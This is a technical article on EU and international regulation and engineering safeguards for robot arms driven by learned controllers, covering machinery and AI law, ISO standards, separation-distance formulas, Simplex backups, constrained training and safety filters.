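Type-examination certificates issued under the old Directive stay valid until they expire, according to the European Commission's minutes. Where the Regulation adds requirements for AI or cybersecurity, a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate for those requirements alone, so manufacturers don't always have to repeat the whole certification.

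### What changed in July 2026

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" AI. A UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) sets out two conditions for AI in machinery to be high-risk. The AI must be a safety component (or itself a product that the machinery law covers), and the product must be subject to third-party assessment. Under the memorandum, Part B products meet the second condition even when the manufacturer can avoid third-party assessment by following harmonised standards. Products outside Annex I are not high-risk under this test.

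The AI Act originally placed machinery in Section A of its Annex I, where its high-risk duties apply directly alongside the product law. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which appeared on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, moved machinery to Section B, where almost none of the AI Act applies directly. The AI Act's test for high-risk status still applies, but the duties have to come from machinery law.

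Article 3 of the amendment therefore orders the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. It must do this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Commission adopts under powers from the Parliament and the Council. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, as well as its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

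The delegated act has to apply, not just be adopted, by 2 August 2028. The Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend this by another two, so the Commission would have to notify them by about the start of June 2028, or the start of April to allow for an extension. Notifying them that late would leave manufacturers almost no time to prepare.

Until machinery law has its own AI standards, Article 3 lets manufacturers rely on harmonised standards or common specifications under the AI Act. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself when suitable standards are missing. This help may also arrive late, since the amendment's recitals give the slow preparation of AI Act standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Oddly, the presumption of conformity concerns requirements for high-risk AI in Annex III, most of which the Commission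 has yet to write.

The essential requirements already in Annex III apply from January 2027 regardless. They include rules for control systems with self-evolving behaviour. For example, such a system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. EU countries may also allow manufacturers to test high-risk AI for machinery in real conditions before sale, under a plan that the manufacturer agrees with an authority. This could help a firm that needs factory data to show that its system is safe.

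### Does the change leave a gap?

In Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation objects that the amendment has replaced definite, directly applicable duties with a promise, and that workers may wait until August 2028 for protection. In the unions' view, standards can't fill the gap, because a standard explains how to meet a legal requirement but can't create one. They give the example of a forklift whose AI-based emergency brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why.

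The legislator's reason, given in recital 42, is that the two laws could overlap and that the specific nature of machinery justifies dealing with its AI in machinery law. The recital sets the 2028 date to avoid a legal gap.

The complaint about the two-year wait is weaker than it sounds, because the same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in all products of this kind to 2 August 2028. Machinery manufacturers would have had no such duties before then even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The unions have a stronger argument about what happens afterwards. In Section A the duties would have started automatically, but in Section B they start only if the Commission finishes its work, and their strength depends on what it writes. EUROGIP describes the aim as reorganising the duties rather than removing them, but has the same reservation about the content of the future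 act.

The unions also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems like the forklift brake. The amendment's definition covers the brake, because an emergency brake is meant to mitigate a risk to people. But the brake's AI might not meet the second condition for being high-risk, which is that a third-party assessment is required. None is required if the network is frozen, "self-evolving" has its narrow meaning, and neither the brake nor the truck fits another entry in Annex I. The delegated act would then not apply to the brake. The unclear term "self-evolving" in Annex I may therefore matter more to workers than the move between sections.

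After talking to businesses, the UK government expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions at present. It follows the matter because the Machinery Regulation also applies in Northern Ireland.

### Which standards give a presumption of conformity

Following a standard is voluntary, but it can make it easier for a manufacturer to show that a machine meets the law. If a machine complies with a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. If a robot standard does not cover trained networks, complying with every clause gives no presumption about them.

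An ISO standard has this effect only after the European bodies CEN and CENELEC adopt a European version and the European Commission cites it for the law in question. Citations under the old Directive do not carry over automatically to the new law. The Commission asked the two bodies for standards to support the new law in its *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025).

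As of April 2026, the Commission had not yet issued its first decision citing standards under the Machinery Regulation. Its experts were checking about 670 existing standards against the new requirements and expected to attach restrictions to any that fell short, naming AI as an example. Industry representatives were worried that the standards would only partly cover AI and cybersecurity. For the connector cell, familiar standards will probably again support the fence and the interlock, with a notice that they don't cover learned safety functions. The builder should check the current list in the Official Journal, including the notes beside each entry, before signing the declaration.

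Even without a presumption, a standard can be useful as evidence of good practice. Six are relevant to learned controllers in industrial robots.

| Document | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots; robot cells and applications | New editions in 2025 |
| ISO 13849-1 | Safety-related parts of machine controls | Current edition from 2023 |
| IEC 61508 | Safety functions in electronic and programmable systems, in any industry | Second edition from 2010, with a third in preparation |
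| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety | Technical report from 2024, without binding requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI and functional safety, as a specification with requirements | Three parts, in draft in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright | In draft in 2025 |

The last two were moving through ISO's committees, so a manufacturer should check their current stage in the ISO catalogue before relying on either.

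ISO 10218 is the natural starting point for a robot arm in a cell. Part 1 is for the company that makes the robot, and part 2 is for the integrator who builds the cell. The 2025 editions describe the robot's safety functions in more detail than the earlier ones and include the rules for robots that share a space with people, which ISO had published separately. They contain no specific method for approving a learned policy, but they are still useful for one because a speed limit or protective stop in the robot's safety controller works the same way whether a script or a neural network commands the motion.

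ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 cover the safety functions. ISO 13849 uses performance levels, while IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. Under both standards, engineers are expected to write safety software from a specification and verify each stage of the work against the previous one. The weights of a trained network are not written from a specification. The software part of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4, and level 2 roughly corresponds to performance level d. This advice applies only to that technique and does not ban neural networks, but the standard also provides no accepted way to use them.

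ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies uses of AI by their relation to the safety function. The most demanding case is AI that makes automatic decisions inside the safety function. Less demanding cases are AI that only assists within the safety system, AI that engineers use as a development tool, and AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for example by triggering it more often. The least demanding case is AI that is separated well enough that it cannot affect the safety function.

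The report then sorts AI technology into three classes by how well existing methods can deal with it. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards. In class II, they can't fully meet those standards, but they can identify the properties the AI needs and find methods to demonstrate them. For class III, no adequate set of methods is known. A small decision tree might belong in class I, while a deep network that interprets camera images will be in class II at best. The report also describes designs in which a conventional component supervises the AI, the arrangement most cell builders need. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn this material into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and worked examples.

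ISO 25785-1 concerns robots that must actively keep their balance. Cutting the power is the usual way to make a fixed arm safe, but it can make a legged robot, such as a four-legged inspection robot or a walking humanoid, fall on someone. If a learned policy keeps the robot upright, balancing may itself be a safety function, and it is then hard to keep the policy out of that function.

### The United States and Great Britain

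The United States has no counterpart to Annex I and does not require federal approval of industrial robots before sale. Federal workplace law mainly applies to employers, who must keep workplaces free from recognised serious hazards and follow general rules on guarding machines and isolating their energy during maintenance. No specific federal rule covers learned robot controllers. The American robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts the 2025 editions of ISO 10218. It is voluntary, but inspectors can use such a standard to show that a hazard was recognised, and customers often write it into contracts. An American plant therefore faces fewer formal steps than a European one, but has less to cite if someone later disputes whether its evidence was sufficient.

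Great Britain still recognises the EU's machinery requirements and the CE marking. The UK government also says in its memorandum that it intends to align the British rules with the Machinery Regulation, but that it has not decided what to do about AI requirements.

### The connector cell, assessed twice

In the original cell, the fence and interlock protect the worker, and the policy is not part of the safety function. The builder records in the risk assessment that no output of the policy can defeat the interlock or move the arm through the fence. It then does not matter whether the policy is self-evolving. Annex I does not list this kind of robot cell, so the builder can assess it without a notified body. The policy is also not high-risk under the AI Act, because the cell does not meet the second condition.

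The builder still has to satisfy Annex III for the whole cell, write the technical documentation and sign the declaration. ISO 10218 and ISO 13849 cover most of the protective equipment. If the builder buys the safety controller as a separate product, the supplier has already had to assess it, possibly with a notified body under Part B. Retraining for a new housing should be a routine change, as long as the documentation already allows for it and the arm's reach, speed and force stay within the limits already assessed.

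Now suppose the builder removes the fence to save space and trains the policy to slow down and steer away from the worker. No other device protects the worker, so the policy performs a safety function. If it keeps learning in service, it falls under Part A and a notified body must assess it. It is then also high-risk under the AI Act, and the new requirements in Annex III should apply to such cells from August 2028.

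If the builder freezes the policy, the answer depends on how the disputed word is read. Freezing changes nothing on Intertek's reading, but on the narrow reading the builder may assess the policy without a third party, and the rules for high-risk AI do not apply. Even then, the builder has to prove almost as much, because the existing parts of Annex III still apply and there is no harmonised standard for learned safety functions to rely on. The policy would be in the most demanding category of use under ISO/IEC TR 5469.

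Combining both jobs in one network also means that the same weights are used to seat connectors and protect the worker. Retraining for a new housing can therefore change how the arm reacts to a person, and the builder has to produce the safety evidence again each time. A builder who wants to remove the fence would do better to protect the worker with a certified laser scanner connected to the safety controller. The policy can still slow the arm near people as an extra, but the risk assessment should not rely on it.

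## Placing conventional safeguards around a learned controller

The most established way to make a learned controller safe is to have separate certified equipment slow or stop the arm when a person could get hurt, whatever the policy commands. The policy only inserts the connectors. Retraining it doesn't affect the safety equipment, including how fast the brakes close.

### Fences, monitored stops and limits on contact

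ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second part of ISO 10218, covers four main safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it measures | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Fence with interlocked gate | Whether the gate is closed | Stops the arm when the gate opens |
| Monitored standstill | Whether a stopped arm moves | Lets the motors stay powered, but cuts the power if the arm moves |
| Speed and separation monitoring | The distance between person and robot, and the robot's speed | Slows the arm as the person approaches and stops it before contact |
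| Power and force limiting | The arm's speed, and the force or torque it exerts | Allows contact but keeps it below a limit for the body part |

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of the standard. The 2011 edition generally required performance level d, with exceptions where the risk assessment justified them. The 2025 edition has a binding annex that sets a minimum level for each safety function.

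None of these safeguards needs the policy to recognise a person, but each works only if the builder has allowed for everything the policy might do. A scripted arm passes through the same points in every cycle, whereas a policy may move the arm somewhere it never went during testing. The fence therefore has to stand outside the arm's full reach, or outside a boundary that the safety controller enforces, and not just outside the path observed in tests.

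The gate must also be far enough from the arm that a person who opens it can't reach the arm before it stops. If the arm takes 0.4 seconds to react and stop, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 m in that time. A lock that keeps the gate shut until the arm has stopped solves this problem. A colleague could also close the gate and restart the arm while someone is inside. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, requires extra protection against restarting wherever a person can stand completely inside the guarded space. Unless sensors monitor that space, the restart button must be out of reach of anyone inside it.

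Monitored standstill suits tasks in which a worker often reaches in briefly, because the arm can resume without restarting its drives. But the policy may keep running during the pause. Wang and colleagues' policy shifts its target by up to 5 mm along each axis ten times a second. If the software kept adding up those shifts during a ten-second stop, the target could move half a metre away, and the arm would lunge towards it on release. The builder should discard all commands from the pause and resume from the arm's measured position.

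Power and force limiting allows the arm to touch people, but only gently. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, a 2025 paper on robots that replan their paths around people, describes how to turn an energy limit into a speed limit. The calculation treats the body part as a spring of stiffness k. Compressing the spring until it pushes back with the maximum permitted force F takes an energy of F²/2k. The arm and the body part, with effective masses m_r and m_h, collide like a single mass μ = m_r·m_h/(m_r + m_h). Setting the kinetic energy ½μv² equal to the spring energy gives

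v_max = F / √(μk).

With an effective arm mass of 10 kg, a hand of 0.6 kg, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a force limit of 150 N (illustrative values, not the standard's), the arm may move at up to 0.73 m/s. This limit assumes the hand can recoil. If the arm traps the hand against a housing, the builder must also limit the force with which the arm keeps pressing. The standard gives limits for both cases for 29 regions of the body.

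The standard also requires the builder to measure the forces and pressures of such contacts. Hartmann and colleagues point out that builders choose the critical measuring points from experience. A scripted path has only a few places where a hand could get trapped, but a policy can approach the same housing from many angles. The builder must then cover the worst points in the whole permitted space, or shrink that space until there are few enough points to measure.

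### Calculating the separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring depends on knowing how close a person may come before the arm must stop. The formula comes from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, and according to Hartmann and colleagues it is now in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out its terms:

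S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds at which the person and the robot approach each other, T_r is the reaction time, T_s the stopping time and S_s the robot's stopping distance. C is the distance a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose the builder of the imaginary connector cell replaces the fence with a laser scanner. The arm moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3.

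| Part of the sum | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel during reaction and stopping | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel during reaction | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion allowance and both position uncertainties | | 0.15 m |
| Protective separation distance | | 1.04 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than 60 per cent of the total. Slowing the arm still reduces the distance a great deal because it also shortens the stopping time. At an arm speed of 0.5 m/s with the same braking, the distance falls to 0.64 m.

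The walking speed of 1.6 m/s matches the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, as summarised in *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* by Pilz, a maker of safety equipment. The summary also gives a speed of 2 m/s for hands and arms. Using that speed would increase the distance in the example to 1.20 m, but the standard permits 1.6 m/s when the distance calculated at 2 m/s exceeds 0.5 m. ISO 10218-2 still cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, and the rules in ISO 10218-2 take precedence for robots, so a builder should work from the annex to ISO 10218-2.

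The 2024 edition also has a formula for moving hazards. ISO added it for mobile machines, but it is a useful check on the robot's part of the sum. The hazard's movement is v₀T − (d/2)t_m² + (a/2)t², where v₀ is the starting speed, T the total response time, d the deceleration and t_m the braking time. The last term covers a machine that is still accelerating at a rate a during the control system's response time t. With no acceleration, the example gives 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 m, the same as the two robot terms in the table. A policy could be accelerating during that response time, so the builder should use the speed limit that the safety controller enforces in the calculation, not the policy's usual speed. The builder should also measure stopping times at the highest speed, heaviest load and longest reach the policy can use. Pilz advises taking the longest of ten measurements.

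The required distance depends heavily on how fast people are expected to move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* used a speed of only 0.8 m/s for the person because its workspace was small, which would reduce the distance in the example to 0.72 m. ISO 13855 does not cover running or jumping. For someone running at 3 m/s, the distance would have to be 1.60 m.

The formula's allowances for uncertainty concern the sensors. It has no term for uncertainty in the policy and needs none, because the calculation assumes the arm is moving straight toward the person at full speed until the brakes take hold. The policy's uncertainty therefore does not change the required distance.

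In practice, the arm can slow down gradually. Solving the sum for the robot's speed gives the highest permitted speed at any distance D from the person. In the notation of Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, with a_s for the braking deceleration and C now including all the allowances, it is

v_max = √(v_h² + (a_s·T_r)² + 2a_s(D − C)) − a_s·T_r − v_h.

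In the connector cell, the arm may move at 0.45 m/s when the worker is 0.6 m away and must stand still at 0.31 m. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simpler rule for a laser scanner with two fields. The arm runs at normal speed while the outer warning field is empty, slows in proportion as the worker approaches, and stops when the worker enters the inner protective field. With boundaries at 1.04 and 0.31 m, this rule would allow 0.40 m/s at 0.6 m, slightly less than the exact formula allows.

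### A trusted backup for an untrusted controller

These safeguards are special cases of a general design called the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three components: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple, trusted backup controller, and a monitor that selects which of the two drives the machine. Engineers originally used the architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. In speed and separation monitoring, the scanner and the safety controller are the monitor, and braking is the backup.

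*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup only needs a simple, verified way of keeping or restoring safety. In the connector cell, a backup that can stop the arm or lift it clear is enough, even if it cannot do the policy's job of inserting connectors.

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the system is still in the backup's region of attraction, the set of states from which it reliably brings the system back to a stable state. If an arm moves at 1 m/s toward a fixture it must not hit, and the reaction time is 0.1 seconds, it travels 0.10 m before reacting and another 0.15 m while braking, so the monitor must intervene at least 0.25 m before the fixture. With a reaction time of 0.01 seconds, 0.16 m would be enough, and the policy would have more room to work.

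A policy that must work close to the fixture needs either a lower speed there or a better backup. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this for mobile robots by preparing several backup controllers and selecting between them during operation. In their tests, the system stayed safe when they injected faults and shielded a controller trained by imitation.

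Calculating the region of attraction is practical only when the machine and the backup are simple. For a small rover, Nesti and colleagues instead used plain limits on speed and on distance from obstacles. They mention that a monitor could also use a network's uncertainty, but they did not test this.

The monitor must keep working when the policy's software crashes, so Nesti and colleagues divided one computer into two isolated parts. One part ran the neural network under an ordinary operating system. The other held the monitor, the backup and the connections to sensors and motors. If the network's output is late, the backup can take over. They tested this on the rover and on a motorised arm that balances a pole, and report that the backup prevented faults caused by the learned component.

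Switching rapidly between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable alone. One remedy is to set a different threshold in each direction, for example switching to the backup at 0.25 m and handing control back only beyond 0.35 m. The builder must also add the communication delay between the two parts to the reaction time.

The monitor's sensors need as much scrutiny as its software. If the monitor locates the fixture with the same camera as the policy, one reflection can give both the wrong position. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes more generally that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces the chance of shared failures. In the connector cell, the joint encoders, which measure the arm's angles directly, would be a better source than the camera for monitoring a boundary around a fixed object.

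### Certified arms and safety computers

Manufacturers increasingly build such safeguards into the robot. According to Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026), the MR-1 is the first high-speed industrial arm with this certification that works without a fence. Sensors in the arm detect moving objects nearby, and the arm adjusts its speed. The company claims 47 safety functions, all at performance level d, and says SGS Fimko, a Finnish testing firm, issued the certificate.

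The certificate covers part 1 of ISO 10218, which applies to the robot alone. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" in part 2 because a builder can validate a complete application as collaborative, including the tool and the workpiece, but not a robot alone. Someone who mounts a blade on the MR-1 still has to assess the blade. The certificate also does not show that a policy running on the arm performs its task well.

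Mantis Robotics also advertises a top speed of 10 m/s and a reach of 0.9 m. At 10 m/s, an arm with the example's reaction time of 0.1 seconds would travel a metre before it began to brake. The announcement gives no reaction or stopping times, so a buyer cannot use it to calculate how far away people must be for the arm to run at full speed.

NVIDIA launched its Halos for Robotics safety computing platform in June 2026. The processor module includes a "safety island", a small computer with its own power, clock and connections, which NVIDIA says is physically isolated from the main computer and capable of safety integrity level 3. One version of the software separates AI programs from safety-critical ones, much as Nesti and colleagues did. NVIDIA offered the software for early access at launch. Using such a component makes certification easier, but the builder still has to show that the finished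 safety function reaches the required level.

Another part of Halos uses cameras mounted around the workplace. 中村 (2026), in *フィジカルAIの次の焦点は「安全」へ*, reports that the system can slow or stop robots and return them to a safe state when poor light or a blocked camera makes detection unreliable. FORT Robotics (2026), a maker of safety controls that has joined NVIDIA's programme, claims that the view from outside the robot reduces costly slowdowns. It calls the result "safety-certifiable", which does not mean that it has been certified.

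These camera systems use AI to detect people, so they are only partly conventional safeguards. A safety island can run the stopping logic reliably, but it cannot react to a person the AI fails to detect.

### Injuries and losses that remain

A policy that controls the gripper can release a part mid-swing. ISO 13855 excludes ejected materials and objects that fall under gravity, so keeping the separation distance does not guarantee protection from them. A connector released at 1 m/s from a height of one metre lands about 0.45 m away, well within the example's separation distance of 1.04 m, but at 10 m/s it would land 4.5 m away. A solid panel would stop it, unlike a scanner. A gripper that keeps its hold when it loses power helps during a stop, but not if the policy commands it to open.

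Sharp tools undermine power and force limiting because injury depends on pressure as well as force. A force of 100 N produces 1 MPa over a square centimetre, but 100 MPa over a square millimetre of blade. ISO 10218-2 therefore calls for rounded edges, larger contact surfaces and soft materials. A tool that has to cut needs a cover or a barrier that keeps people away. The standard doesn't cover dangerous loads such as molten metal or acids.

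These safeguards are mostly not meant to prevent damage to goods. A policy can bend the pins on every connector in a shift without triggering the scanner. A force limit that protects a hand may also be far too high for the product. Stranghöner and colleagues, for example, limited contact to 5 N to protect theirs. Preventing such damage calls for quality checks, or for filters that correct individual commands before the arm carries them out.

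Needless stops can make a safe cell uneconomic. Parma and colleagues simulated a pick-and-place robot near a person for 15,000 seconds. With a standard separation monitor, which treated the person as always approaching at 1.6 m/s, the robot completed 41 laps. With a controller that predicted the person's movement from measured acceleration, it completed 789 laps but reached only 93 per cent of its waypoints, compared with all of them under the standard monitor.

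The difference would be much smaller in a cell that a worker enters once an hour. The faster controller was also less strict. In a test on a real arm, the robot was sometimes still moving towards the person when the predicted gap had fallen below the minimum. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger allowance to deal with this, which would reduce the gain. *Data-Driven Configuration* proposes another option, using camera records to fit the protective fields to where people walk.

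Even a justified stop can cause harm, so *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends interrupting the robot at random points during testing and checking the result against an approved plan. For the connector arm, the tests should include stops during free movement, with a part half inserted, and with a dummy hand trapped beneath the gripper.

Walking robots are the hardest to safeguard because they can topple over when they stop. Agility Robotics plans to use NVIDIA's platform to detect people near Digit, its humanoid robot. Better detection helps determine when the robot must stop, but not how it can stop without falling. If a robot 1.7 m tall falls over without bending, it can hit someone 1.7 m from its feet, so the separation distance would have to include that reach.

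A humanoid therefore needs a backup that keeps it upright or lowers it to the floor. If only a learned policy can balance the robot, no simple, trusted controller can take over. The builder can then keep people far enough away that the robot cannot fall on them, suspend it from an overhead support, or choose a machine with a wheeled base that stays upright without power.

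## Limiting the controller with constrained training and safety filters

Besides placing safeguards around the policy, engineers can limit the policy itself. During training, they can set a limit on harmful outcomes so that the policy learns to avoid them. In operation, they can add a safety filter, which checks each command before it reaches the motors and changes or blocks it if it could lead to harm.

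### A limit on average cost

The standard model for constrained training is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost c to the usual states, actions and rewards. In the imaginary connector cell, c could be 1 for a step in which the arm hits the fixture and 0 for every other step. Training then searches for the policy π that maximises the expected return

J_r(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

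while keeping the expected total cost of a cycle within a limit d:

J_c(π) = E[c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …] ≤ d.

The Lagrangian method puts a price λ on each unit of cost. It combines the two goals into L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), then looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible and the price (never below zero) that makes it as small as possible. In practice, the training program repeats three steps:

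1. Run the current policy for a batch of cycles and record the rewards and costs.
2. Improve the policy in the usual way, but with r − λc in place of the reward r.
3. Compare the average cost with the limit and change the price to max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a step size.

Suppose the limit is 0.01 collisions per cycle, the penalty per collision starts at zero, and the step size η is 100. If the first batch averages 0.05 collisions per cycle, the penalty rises to 4. If the next averages 0.03, it rises to 6. Once the average falls to 0.008, the penalty drops to 5.8. If training goes well, the penalty settles at a value where the policy just meets the limit.

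This saves engineers from having to choose a fixed penalty, which is difficult. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to follow a path that extended slightly beyond its permitted space. Without a penalty, the drone broke a limit in 82.8 per cent of training steps. Penalties of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 reduced this to 78.0, 67.0 and 74.5 per cent respectively, and training failed with larger penalties. Constrained training can also fail. In the same study, constrained policy optimisation, another method for constrained decision processes, did not learn the task.

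Constrained training needs no model of the machine, because the policy learns about costs from experience. This also means that the policy usually has to cause some collisions before it can avoid them. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) therefore see the potential of constrained training mainly in settings where an unsafe action does no major damage.

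The limit also applies only to an average. At 2,880 insertions per shift, a limit of 0.01 collisions per cycle permits about 29 collisions. The policy may well use the whole allowance, because if rushing earns more reward, the best permitted policy rushes until its average collision rate reaches the limit. An average can also hide concentrated risk. If one connector in ten is a rare type, the policy could collide in 10 per cent of those insertions and in none of the others while meeting the limit. Some versions of the method discount costs as well as rewards. With a γ of 0.97, a collision 100 steps into a cycle then counts for only about 5 per cent as much as an immediate one.

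Engineers can tighten the limit, but a tighter limit is harder to check. Allowing one collision per year of 250 shifts corresponds to a limit of about 1.4 collisions per million insertions. Confirming that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 2.2 million insertions without a collision, or three years of production.

### Critics that predict failure

To judge individual actions, engineers can train a safety critic, which estimates future failure the way an ordinary critic estimates future reward. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier examples. SQRL trains a critic to predict the probability of a later failure, then uses it to restrict the policy while the policy learns a new task. Recovery RL adds a separate policy used only to return the system to safety.

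Sue and colleagues distinguish unsafe states from irrecoverable ones, in which nothing has gone wrong yet but no action can prevent a failure. If the connector arm is moving toward the fixture at 1 m/s and needs 0.15 m to brake, it is already in an irrecoverable state when it is 0.1 m away.

The critic learns from a separate reward. Each step outside the unsafe region earns a reward between 0 and 1, which increases with distance from the region. Entering the region at step t incurs a penalty of 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)). The factor γᵗ cancels the discounting, which would otherwise make the penalty for a distant failure negligible. With γ = 0.97, the penalty discounted to the start of an attempt is 33.3 regardless of when the failure happens, and it always exceeds the total discounted reward earned before it. The value is therefore negative for states that lead unavoidably to failure and positive for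 states from which the system can stay safe.

The filter lets the policy's action through if its estimated value Q_safe exceeds a threshold ε, and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest Q_safe. Sue and colleagues prove that this keeps the system safe with ε = 0, provided that Q_safe is exactly optimal. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold for a trained network, which only approximates the optimum. They suggest raising ε to make the filter more cautious, but engineers must test how far to raise it. The tests so far covered a simulated point mass, a simulated car and a real soft robotic limb, all much simpler to keep safe than an industrial arm near a person.

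### Training on real hardware under a force limit

A policy that trains on a real robot makes its early mistakes with real parts. SHaRe-RL, which Stranghöner and colleagues used for connector insertion, allows these mistakes but limits the damage each one can do.

After the hand-written steps, the policy handles only the final insertion, where the clearance is 0.2 to 0.4 mm. It controls two sideways directions and the twist of the connector, while fixed settings govern the other axes. Half of each training batch comes from the human demonstrations and half from practice on the arm. Operators stepped in often at first but had stopped by the end of the three hours.

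These restrictions also made learning faster. HIL-SERL is a similar method, but it has no hand-written steps and leaves all six axes to the policy. After the same training time, it succeeded in 65 per cent of trials, compared with 100 per cent for SHaRe-RL. Without the operator's corrections, SHaRe-RL reached 45 per cent. The SHaRe-RL policy also worked on two connector types that were not used in training, although it took longer. Each result comes from only two training runs.

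The force limit adapts to contact. It starts at 30 N, and once the sensor measures a contact force F, it shrinks to α(F) × 30 N, where

α(F) = α_min + (1 − α_min)e^(−F/θ).

Engineers choose α_min and then calculate the θ at which the limit settles at the desired force, here 5 N. The calculation assumes perfectly rigid contact and a controller that always pushes as hard as the limit allows, so each measured force equals the previous limit. For example, an α_min of 0.15 gives a θ of about 1.27 N. After a first push of 30 N, the limits in the next three steps are then 4.5, 5.2 and 4.9 N.

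Depending on α_min, the limit can also fail to settle. With α_min at 0.10, each high reading lowers the limit too far and the following low reading raises it too far, so the force keeps swinging above and below 5 N. To prevent this, Stranghöner and colleagues require the slope of α at the target force, multiplied by the maximum force, to have a magnitude below 1. This product has a magnitude of 0.39 in the example that settles and 1.04 in the one that keeps swinging.

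The adaptive limit also slowed the work less than a constant one. People demonstrating the task under the adaptive limit succeeded every time and took 4.5 seconds on average. Under a constant limit like HIL-SERL's, which applies equally in free movement, they succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts and took 5.2 seconds.

The proven bound applies to the force after it has settled. Even in the ideal calculation, the force at first contact can reach 30 N. A moving arm adds a spike from its own momentum, which a limit on the commanded force does not remove. The mechanism therefore does not replace a speed limit for protecting a hand.

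### Checking each command

A safety filter can come with a proof that covers every command, however badly the policy has learned. The proof works by induction. The filter approves a command only if every state that could result is safe and has at least one further command that the filter could approve. If the robot starts in such a state, it never runs out of approved commands. However, the filter must also reject harmless commands that it can't verify.

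Krasowski and colleagues sort filters by how they handle an unapproved command. Replacement substitutes another command, such as braking. Projection picks the approved command closest to the original. Masking removes unapproved commands from the policy's choices beforehand. In their tests on a simulated pendulum and drone, all three kept the system safe, and replacement gave the best average performance across five training algorithms. These are small benchmark tasks, so the ranking may not hold for a six-joint arm.

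Filters also differ in how they decide whether a command is safe. The guarantees in the table hold only to the extent that the model is accurate.

| Filter | Condition checked | Model needed | Guarantee | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield from logical rules | The command cannot lead to a broken rule | A finite list of states and the transitions between them | The rules always hold | Heavy preparation, then quick checks |
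| Control barrier function | The safety margin does not shrink too fast | Equations of motion | The margin never falls below zero | A small optimisation at each step |
| Predictive filter | A plan that ends in a safe state remains available | Equations of motion with a bound on their error | All limits hold at every future step | A large optimisation at each step |
| Reachability analysis | The arm can stop before it meets any space a person could reach | The arm's braking and tracking error, and people's top speed | The arm is at rest before contact | About half a millisecond per check in the work of Thumm and Althoff |

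Engineers often call any safety filter a "shield", but early shields enforced rules in temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events. For example, a rule might forbid insertion before the gripper has detected a part. Software converts the rules and a model of the machine into a network of states and works out in advance which actions could lead to a violation.

The method suits the planner that orders the steps of a robot's task, which has few states, but not the movement of the arm. Dividing six joint angles and six joint speeds into just ten values each would produce 10¹² states, and the preparation time grows exponentially with the number of states.

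### A barrier around the fixture

A control barrier function describes safety as a margin h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter lets the margin shrink only in proportion to what is left of it:

dh/dt ≥ −k·h,

where k is a gain that engineers choose. Suppose the connector arm moves straight towards a fixture at speed v. It is 0.5 m away and must stay at least 0.2 m away, so the margin is 0.3 m. The margin shrinks at speed v, and the condition becomes v ≤ k·h. With a gain of 2 per second, the highest permitted approach speed is

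2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6 m/s.

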